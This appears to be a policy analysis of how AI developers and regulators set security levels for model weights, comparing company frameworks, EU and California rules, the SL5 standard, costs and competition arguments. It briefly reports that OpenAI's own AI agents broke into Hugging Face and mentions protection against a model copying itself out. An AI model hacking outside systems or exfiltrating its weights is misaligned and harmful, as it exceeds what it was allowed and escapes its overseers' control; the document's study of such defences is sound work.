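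Onward transfer doesn't mean that every dangerous model needs SL5, because some thieves are much more likely than others to share what they steal. An activist who wants all models to be public would share the weights at once. A criminal group that makes money by selling or publishing stolen data might also share them if the developer refused to pay. For a weapons model, such a group is nearly as dangerous as its worst customer, even if it has no interest in weapons. RAND puts major criminal groups in OC3, so the matching rule supports SL3 for this model more strongly than it supports Google's 2+. Whether the rule supports SL4 depends mainly on how likely states are to lose or share their copies before open models catch up.

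## Minimum levels, exemptions and laws that name attacker interest

Google and Anthropic both explain which thieves their security levels should stop and why those thieves matter. Other developers give less reasoning. They mostly tie stronger protection of weights to a model's dangerous abilities, and hardly any mention what the model would be worth to a thief. The EU and California let the developer choose the security level, while a US defence law reportedly uses attacker interest as a separate criterion.

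### Five companies' policies

METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found provisions on weight security in all but that of the Korean company Naver. The table below covers five of the twelve. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI come from passages METR quoted at the time, which the companies may have since revised.

| Company | What triggers stronger weight security | Attackers named | Commercial value |
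|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement, with stricter safeguards at "Critical" | Insiders | Not given as a reason |
| Microsoft | High or critical risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Not given as a reason |
| Amazon | Crossing a threshold in weapons, hacking or automated AI research | "Malicious actors" in general | Not given as a reason |
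| Meta | High or critical risk in hacking or in chemical and biological weapons | None in particular | Only as a limit on how much security is practicable |
| xAI | Nothing; one standard applies whatever the model can do | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state | Not given as a reason |

Microsoft gives basic protection to any model it flags as possibly dangerous in its first round of checks. A high-risk model gets security that should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Those measures would make sense against states, but Microsoft doesn't name states as attackers in the passages METR quotes. It also doesn't argue there, as the matching rule would require, that criminals and insiders are the thieves who would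 do the most harm with a high-risk model.

Amazon guards model weights because an intruder could remove a model's safeguards and restore the dangerous ability. It already encrypts all its frontier models and trains them on isolated networks, so a model that crosses a threshold receives additional protection.

Meta is the only one of the five to bring in commercial considerations, and they weaken its commitment to protect a critical-risk model from hacking, which applies only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta's thresholds do cover economic harm caused by a model. The dangers it lists include a model that can automatically steal a company's most important trade secrets and one that can run large-scale scams. The policy would therefore require more protection for a model because it could steal other companies' secrets, but not because the model was itself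 a valuable secret.

xAI's policy starts from the attacker. It says that its security is sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. If a model became much more dangerous in a state's hands, nothing in the quoted standard would raise the level. xAI also guards against distillation, because it lets others reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing. That saving is part of what a copier gains, but xAI's stated aim is to stop advanced AI from spreading without permission, and it doesn't mention lost sales.

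Some of the other frameworks come closer to using value or interest. Magic, which develops coding models, wants to protect its weights and other "resource-intensive outputs of our training process", but the specific measures it promises begin only when a model proves good at something dangerous. Before release, NVIDIA restricts access to the weights of any model with frontier abilities, whether or not those abilities are harmful. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, wants any model that could help state programmes to be secure against theft by attackers with state support, which resembles the matching rule.

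### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas needs security controls while it is still in development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that these controls are the only response to self-improvement at that threshold, while models that reach it in the other two areas also need safeguards against misuse by customers. The framework calls for an analysis of likely threats, but the passages METR quotes don't specify which attackers the controls for a High model must stop.

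A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its obligations under California and EU rules. It lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, constant monitoring and approval by several people. It doesn't connect these protections to the risk tiers it defines elsewhere, so an outsider couldn't tell from this document alone whether OpenAI protects its most dangerous model better than its least dangerous one. The only attackers it singles out are insiders.

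In 2025, OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to a Critical model. It had to decide in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach that threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that all work involving Astra or other hacking models now required the company's strictest safeguards. OpenAI raised its security while the hazard was still uncertain. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

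Many of these safeguards protect against the model itself. OpenAI introduced them after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in July. The company now isolates code that its models write, and it has designed its networks so that one compromised program can't reach the internet by itself. Fewer ways out of the network also make it harder for a human thief to remove the weights. But OpenAI doesn't discuss who might want to steal Astra when it explains the safeguards, so they would presumably be the same if no state had shown any interest in it.

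A model's security also depends on everyone else who handles it. OpenAI planned to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that test Astra so that they could run the riskier tests safely.

Google has only one threshold for hacking. A model like Astra would get the same recommended level, 2+, as a much weaker model that had just crossed the threshold, unless Google chose a higher level. OpenAI has two thresholds and can distinguish between such models, but it hasn't published a RAND level for either threshold.

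### The EU's security goal

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but they may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to request information, access models or order recalls were due to begin a year later.

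The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public. Companies that sign must protect these models well enough to keep the systemic risks from theft or unauthorised release "acceptable". They must also define a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also reflect the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models.

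Security under the Code is meant to limit harm to the public, so hazard is the reason for having it. But a company also has to name the attackers it expects, which requires considering who would want the model. A company that expects a foreign intelligence agency to try to steal the model would have trouble defending a security goal that leaves out states. The Code doesn't convert hazard or attacker interest into a RAND level, and companies define their own risk tiers, so two companies with similar models could set different goals.

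The Code is more specific about the protective measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that companies must keep a secure register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, prevent copying to devices they don't manage, and inspect data centres for unauthorised people and equipment. These precautions help against many kinds of thief, but following them doesn't by itself show that a company could stop the attackers named in its goal.

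METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn these duties into required levels. It would require RAND's SL3 before a company develops a model that meets any of these conditions:

- The model can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, succeeding half the time.
- It makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
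- It can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

For the third condition, METR allows for a level above SL3 and asks for protection against a model that tries to copy itself out. All three conditions concern what the model can do, so the example clearly sets the level by hazard. A model that many thieves want but that meets none of the conditions wouldn't need SL3. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the measures may be insufficient.

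A company could try to count a rival country's progress as a systemic risk. METR's example includes economic security and the concentration of power among the risks a developer should review. Officials could use this to argue for protecting a chip-design model, but the developer would still have to decide that its theft would do enough harm to be unacceptable.

### The exemption for models that open ones surpass

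The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption roughly follows both hazard and attacker interest, which both fall when open models catch up.

The owner's loss from a theft can stay large after attacker interest and model hazard have both fallen. Suppose a company sells a harmless general-purpose model that drafts contracts better than any other. It scores 340 on an index of general ability on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337. If the comparison uses that index, the company isn't exempt. The next month, an open model that scores 345 comes out, and EU law no longer requires the company to secure its weights. Law firms may still pay for the better contracts, and a competitor may still want to steal the model. Under the exemption, the owner decides how much protection that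 business deserves.

Even before the open model appears, the Code requires security that keeps systemic risks acceptable, not security that stops every competitor's spies. Fairly ordinary measures might be enough for a harmless model, but the company would have to support its claim that the model is harmless. Under the Code's general principles, measures will often have to match at least the state of the art unless a company can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced.

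A model for making video clips would probably fall outside the chapter because it isn't a general-purpose model, so its owner would need no exemption, no matter how much the weights were worth.

The exemption is riskier for a model that is weaker overall but dangerous in one respect. Suppose a general-purpose model scores only 330 but has learned from unpublished experiments on a virus. If "inferior" means a lower general score, the developer could drop the model's protection even though no open model has the dangerous ability. The developer could not do so if the word means inferior in every ability that matters for systemic risk. METR's restatement of the exemption refers only to "capabilities", which could mean either. The second reading better fits the Code's aim of limiting harm.

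### California's law and the federal rules

California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. METR's quotation of the law contains no security level or list of attackers. A developer that promises only sensible precautions therefore has a weaker obligation than one that promises to stop organised criminals. This gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises, which may partly explain why OpenAI's document for California doesn't assign a level to each tier.

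The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the things the law lists, such as giving expert help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. A theft that cost the owner of a video generator $2 billion in sales would not qualify on that loss alone. The duty to describe weight security is broader and applies to the developer's frontier models whether or not they are dangerous.

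The law covers only frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It therefore covers a very large model even if it is harmless, but almost certainly not the university's virus model.

The US Commerce Department used the same figure in a January 2025 export rule that controlled the weights of closed models above the threshold. It abandoned the rule that May. Training compute is partly a measure of attacker interest, because it indicates how much a thief without enough chips would save. It is also a rough sign of ability, and therefore of hazard. Regulators who use compute don't have to choose between interest and hazard, but compute measures neither well. For example, a large closed model's training compute stays the same even if an open model makes it hardly worth stealing. The export rule also mainly covered lawful transfers abroad, and a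 licence requirement doesn't stop theft.

The clearest legal reference to attacker interest is reportedly in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. Its AI security provision, apparently section 1513, reportedly singles out the systems of highest interest to cyber threat actors. If so, a model could receive priority because hostile hackers want it, even if tests found nothing dangerous in it. Federal agencies already use a similar criterion when they designate high value assets.

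Attacker interest is a more practical criterion for the military than for most regulators. Defence officials have access to intelligence about what foreign hackers are looking for, and the military itself suffers if an adversary copies a system it uses. A model that plans fuel deliveries might be useless for making weapons, yet an enemy could study it to predict where supplies would go. Even if such a system is given priority, someone still has to decide whether it should withstand a criminal group, an ordinary state operation or a state's top-priority effort.

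*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the US government early access to "covered models". A classified threshold determines which models are covered. The part of the order that RUSI describes concerns access to models, not the protection of their weights. If officials reused the threshold for weight security, a developer might learn that its model needed more protection without learning whether the reason was the model's abilities or a foreign state's plans. RUSI is concerned that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics, and the same objection would apply to secret decisions about how well companies must protect them.

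### Sensitivity levels for staff

The SL5 Task Force, an industry group that Thiergart co-leads, uses hazard to decide what needs the strongest protection and attacker interest to explain how strong that protection must be. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) apply it to "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds chosen by the organisation that holds them. They expect the standard to be used mainly at a company close to fully automating AI research. They plan for OC5 operations because states would have strong incentives to take such a company's model or to stop rivals from getting it.

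Commercial value is also part of this reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's economic value to come increasingly from research inside the company and less from paying customers. The most valuable model might then have no sales, so a company that ranked its models by revenue could leave it poorly guarded.

An organisation assigns every job one of the standard's five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access the job gives to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for ordinary company access, and SenL-5 is for people entrusted with the weights.

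The obligations increase with the level. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the top two levels also go through interviews. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must also report travel. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after people leave. Employers repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

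luiscosio, a forum contributor who reports having helped with the framework, describes it differently. In his account, the levels are labels for assets such as weights, training data and test sets, because "Not everything in a lab is equally dangerous". The two descriptions are compatible if a job takes its level from the most sensitive asset it involves. The published standard, however, assigns the levels to positions.

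In both versions the level depends on what a person could expose, and nobody has to judge how likely a foreign agency is to approach that person. Reporting contacts and travel is still a response to attacker interest, since it helps the company notice recruitment attempts. An engineer with full access to a harmless video generator would probably have a low sensitivity level, even if competitors were eager to hire or bribe them. The company could raise that level by choosing a threshold that the generator passes, because the standard lets organisations choose their own thresholds.

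### Four ways to write the rule

These policies and laws suggest four basic designs for a rule on weight security. The table applies each to three of the models discussed earlier, using the same rough levels. It assumes that a rival state's economic progress doesn't count as a public harm.

| Design | Closest example | Video generator | Chip-design model | University virus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
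| Hazard only | METR's example framework | SL2 | SL2 | SL4 or SL5 |
| Hazard as a minimum, with voluntary additions | Google's framework | SL2 required; the owner may add more | SL2 required; the owner may add more | SL4 or SL5 |
| The higher of hazard and interest | High value assets, roughly | SL3 | SL4 or SL5 | SL4 or SL5 |
| Interest named directly | The defence act, as reported | SL3 | SL4 or SL5 | SL1 or SL2 |

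The first two designs differ little as laws, because few laws would forbid a company to buy extra security, but they differ more as company policies. If a company's security team can ask for money only when a model crosses a danger threshold, the video generator stays at SL2 even though its theft could ruin the company. In practice, companies also have ordinary reasons to protect their property. OpenAI's general security programme, for example, covers weights, training data and customer data as critical assets.

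Voluntary additions work well for the video generator, whose owner would choose SL3 anyway to limit its own losses. They work less well for the chip-design model, because a company responds to its own loss, not the thief's gain. Suppose there is a 90% chance each year that a state will try to steal this model, and a theft would cost the owner $300 million. With the costs and state success rates used earlier, SL3 saves the owner $81 million a year and costs $50 million. SL4 would save another $108 million but cost another $500 million, so the owner stops at SL3, which a state's top-priority operation would probably defeat.

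Whether this is a failure depends on how much the theft harms everyone else. SL4 is worth its cost only if a theft would cause a total loss of at least about $1.4 billion, so the public's share would have to be at least $1.1 billion. A government that believes a rival's better chips would do that much damage has a reason to require SL4 or help pay for it. But that reason is public harm, so the government could write the rule in terms of hazard, as long as it stated which harm it meant.

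The third design avoids that argument by requiring SL4 or SL5 as soon as a capable state wants the model. It is also the most cautious, because a mistake about either hazard or interest can't lower the level while the other is high. But it would require at least SL3 for seven of the eight models compared earlier, all except the old one that open models have matched. The trading firm would have to protect its price predictions to a legal standard, with inspections, although a theft would mostly move profits from one firm to another.

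This design can also require strong security where expected harm is low, because taking the higher of two levels ignores the lower one. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting attacker interest raise the level only for models that pose some minimum hazard. The video generator and the trading model would then stay at the level their hazard requires, while a moderately dangerous hacking model could move up because states want it.

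The fourth design protects the models thieves want and can leave the virus model almost undefended. It can make the public worse off by driving thieves from well-guarded, fairly harmless models to dangerous ones. Naming attacker interest suits a defence department protecting its own systems, because what an enemy wants to know is often what the department needs to hide. It suits a general safety law much less, because many of the thefts it would prevent harm only the owner.

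The EU Code and the SL5 standard both cover a model only if it is dangerous enough, and then take into account the attackers likely to target it, so neither fits neatly into any of the four designs. A valuable model with little hazard therefore needs no special protection under either, no matter how many competitors want it. Attacker interest affects the level only for models whose theft could seriously harm the public.

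## When the required level cannot be reached or costs too much

In late 2026, the leading American developers could probably meet the security levels that some hazard rules set for weapons and hacking. But a rule based on state interest would require them to reliably stop a determined state, which they could not do.

### Actual security in 2026

The best public evidence about actual security levels is a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the rating applies to each company as a whole, not to the protection of any particular model. Reuters could not verify the story.

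Anthropic objected that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, since an outsider can overlook both defences and weaknesses. But it matters mainly for judging whether Anthropic has reached SL3, because the company itself doesn't claim it can stop the most sophisticated state attacks.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers weight security in an appendix. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that the company's ASL-3 protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers. Faisal reports that Anthropic is investing heavily in becoming able to stop them.

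Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out insiders, which may help explain a rating just below SL3. RAND's OC3 includes an insider with real access, so a company could meet the ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If she was right, the levels have hardly changed since. The companies may still have improved a great deal, because staying at the same level requires better defences as attackers' tools improve. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company isn't the same as reaching its weights, but a three-person team has far fewer resources than a state.

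Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. The company is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Stricter checks on customers and better protection against distillation also make the weights more attractive to steal.

Whether SL3 is enough depends on the rule:

| Basis for the level | Level for a leading model | Shortfall at SL3 |
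|---|---|---|
| State interest | SL4 or SL5 | One or two levels |
| Google's thresholds for weapons and hacking | 2+ | None |
| Anthropic's recommendation for models that dramatically accelerate AI research | Roughly SL4 | One level |
| The SL5 Task Force's plan for a company close to automating AI research | SL5 | Two levels |

For weapons and hacking, whether a company at SL3 has enough security therefore depends on which rule is used. For AI research, SL3 is too low whether the level is based on hazard or on state interest. This is already a practical problem for Anthropic, which said in November that it had met its threshold for AI research.

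### What the higher levels cost

The clearest public guide to the cost of SL5 is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which lists what a company would have to build. It requires a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would contain the weights and all the systems that need direct access to them, including those that train and run the model. Each enclave must be in a single facility built to rules adapted from those for US intelligence sites. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave.

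A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if other defences failed. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, giving the company time to notice. But the limit would also hinder training one model at several sites, which requires moving large amounts of data between them. Under the standard, transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

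Restrictions on staff would also slow research. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She added that government clearances take too long, that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, also expects that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow development.

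The largest cost might be lost sales. Thiergart considered it an open question whether a company could keep running a model for customers at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could already build very secure data centres for running models. But limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would make them unsuitable for most purposes, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. A company could protect an especially dangerous model this way, but would probably lose most of the model's commercial income. That would matter less if the company used the model mainly for its own research.

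SL4 should be easier to reach than SL5, since Thiergart thought only SL5 required coordination between industry and government. A company that can't reach SL4 this year still has good reason to adopt some of its measures instead of stopping at SL3. In the earlier invented example, a state's attempt had a 50% chance of success at SL3 and a 10% chance at SL4. Measures that reduced the chance to 30% would provide half the benefit of moving to SL4, possibly for much less than half the cost. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data and requires two people to approve access to weights.

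### Why preparation has to start early

RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, sufficient security would require investments "starting today". Thiergart and colleagues devote the first version of their standard to work that takes years, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Chip makers also need years to develop new security features, so AI companies must ask for them while a chip is still in design.

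The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, since OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

Six months is also about how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. If a developer activated SL5 only after a test showed its model was dangerous, it might finish just as a comparable model became free to download. The weights would have had weaker protection for most of the time that stealing them mattered. The developer therefore needs to activate the protection based on a forecast, and to have started building it years earlier.

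IFP, a US think tank, argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop them, covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. IFP is probably right that preparation has little direct effect on research, since nobody has to work under the strictest rules until the company activates them, but it still takes money and skilled engineers. Suppose preparation costs $300 million a year for three years, and there is a one-in-three chance that the company will then need SL5. Preparing is worthwhile if having SL5 on time would be worth more than $2.7 billion. A benefit that large is plausible for a model that can automate AI research, but not for a video generator.

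A developer that reaches a threshold unprepared can delay further training, restrict who uses the model, or continue with too little protection. Even a leading company can accept some delay. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to weight security.

### The collective-action argument

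A developer may argue that delaying would do no good because its competitors would continue anyway. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The old policy promised to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now worries that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, so it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations, including SL4, by itself.

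Applied to theft, the argument is that protecting one model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. Suppose better security reduces one company's yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%, thefts are independent of one another, and the first theft of any equivalent model does all the harm.

| Equivalent models at other companies | Reduction in the chance of at least one theft |
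|---|---|
| None | 15 percentage points |
| One, with a 50% chance of theft | 7.5 points |
| Four, each with a 50% chance of theft | 0.94 points |
| Four, each with a 5% chance of theft | 12.2 points |

If its four competitors are badly protected, the company's extra security does little to prevent the harm. It does about 13 times as much if they are well protected, so the argument supports rules that bind every developer. But even a small reduction in the chance of theft can be worth paying for. If a theft would do $100 billion in harm, lowering its yearly chance by 0.94 percentage points prevents $940 million in expected harm a year, while SL4 cost an extra $500 million in the earlier example.

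These numbers also understate the benefit of security if a second theft would add harm. A criminal gang that steals one company's model probably won't share it with a spy agency, so the agency might still need to steal another.

The argument can justify a lower level only if competitors' models match the company's in the dangerous ability, the same attackers can get them, and the extra security would take away from something that benefits the public, such as safety research. If the company is well ahead, the argument is only an excuse. The comparison is especially hard to make for unreleased models, because a company rarely knows what its competitors have. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic could hardly be sure that a thief could get an equivalent of Model 2 elsewhere.

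The argument from competition is also weaker for weight security than for a pause, because security protects the company's own sales and lead, and some measures barely slow research. A company can therefore cite competition as a reason to leave out only those measures that would seriously hold it back.

Anthropic has rules that limit its own use of the argument. If it has or will soon have a model past its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will match their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve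 any risk report in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

The first two promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its own judgement. An outside inspector could make the promises more useful by telling each company whether the others have adequate protection, without revealing how their systems work.

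### The charge of convenience

Critics can argue that developers favour hazard rules because these rules let them keep roughly the security they already have. The timing of Anthropic's changes is some evidence for this. In May 2025, the company dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from a security standard just before the standard took effect. Its February 2026 rewrite dropped the ASL-4 requirement for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, nine months before the company said it had met its research threshold. Under the old requirement, Anthropic might have had to provide protection that it says no frontier developer has. However, it revised the threshold in April and July 2026, so the old requirement might not have applied.

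The choice of which hazards to count is probably better evidence. Hacking isn't one of the four dangers rated in Anthropic's August report, although ai.rud.is considers it the main reason for the report's changes. thezvi finds the omission odd but understands the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough. As with the 2025 policy's thresholds, leaving out hacking will probably result in too little protection against states.

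Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security.

thezvi expects developers to change a threshold, or find another way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed one. He would prefer them to keep their commitments even when a threshold seems not to matter, since developers rushing to release a model will find excuses. But he accepts that they must sometimes be able to relax a rule. If they never could, they would have to avoid strict rules from the start.

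An argument that is convenient for the companies can still be correct, and their motives are hard to establish. A more useful test is whether they let hazard set the security level even when that requires more of them. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to Astra before it had confirmed how dangerous the model was. Anthropic recommended roughly SL4 based on its assessment of hazard, but did not promise to reach that level alone.

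Developers can reply that proportionate security frees resources for the most dangerous models. With the invented costs used earlier, moving 11 separately protected models from SL2 to SL3 would cost $550 million a year. For the same money, a company could move the most dangerous model to SL4 and leave the other ten at SL2. That would clearly be the better choice if those ten were harmless.

The saving is smaller when models share computers and staff, because protecting one model then partly protects the rest. The reply is stronger when the main drawback is slower research. For example, the design by Thiergart and colleagues applies its strictest rules to the weight enclaves and lets AI models run research experiments outside them.

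The reply also assumes that companies spend what they save on protecting their most dangerous models. There is little public sign of this so far, since Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers. The charge of convenience is more persuasive against how companies choose and enforce their thresholds than against using hazard to set the level.

### What governments could supply

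Governments could start by telling developers more about the threat. Mehta reports that Rosen wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports as the second-highest priority. This information would help a company decide which attackers to prepare for, but the defences would still need funding.

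Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a high security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. She also suggests that intelligence agencies test their defences. Thiergart and colleagues add that private employers may be unable to vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers. Taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for security that a company already has reason to buy to avoid its own losses.

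A company that followed government security advice could still have its weights stolen. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using AI to break into several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). This doesn't show that SL5 is impossible, because an agency's ordinary networks may be much easier to attack than an isolated weight enclave.

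Information and subsidies also leave each company free to spend less than its competitors. Mehta quotes Neuberger as saying that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic thinks outside bodies should probably govern all relevant frontier developers. These bodies would decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic wants the bodies to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

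A law that required SL4 immediately would force companies either to stop work on the models it covered or to ask for exemptions. Lawmakers could instead set deadlines for the slow parts, such as secure buildings and staff vetting, and require SL4 only after companies have had time to prepare. A national law wouldn't bind foreign developers with equally dangerous models, which is one reason to coordinate the rules between countries.
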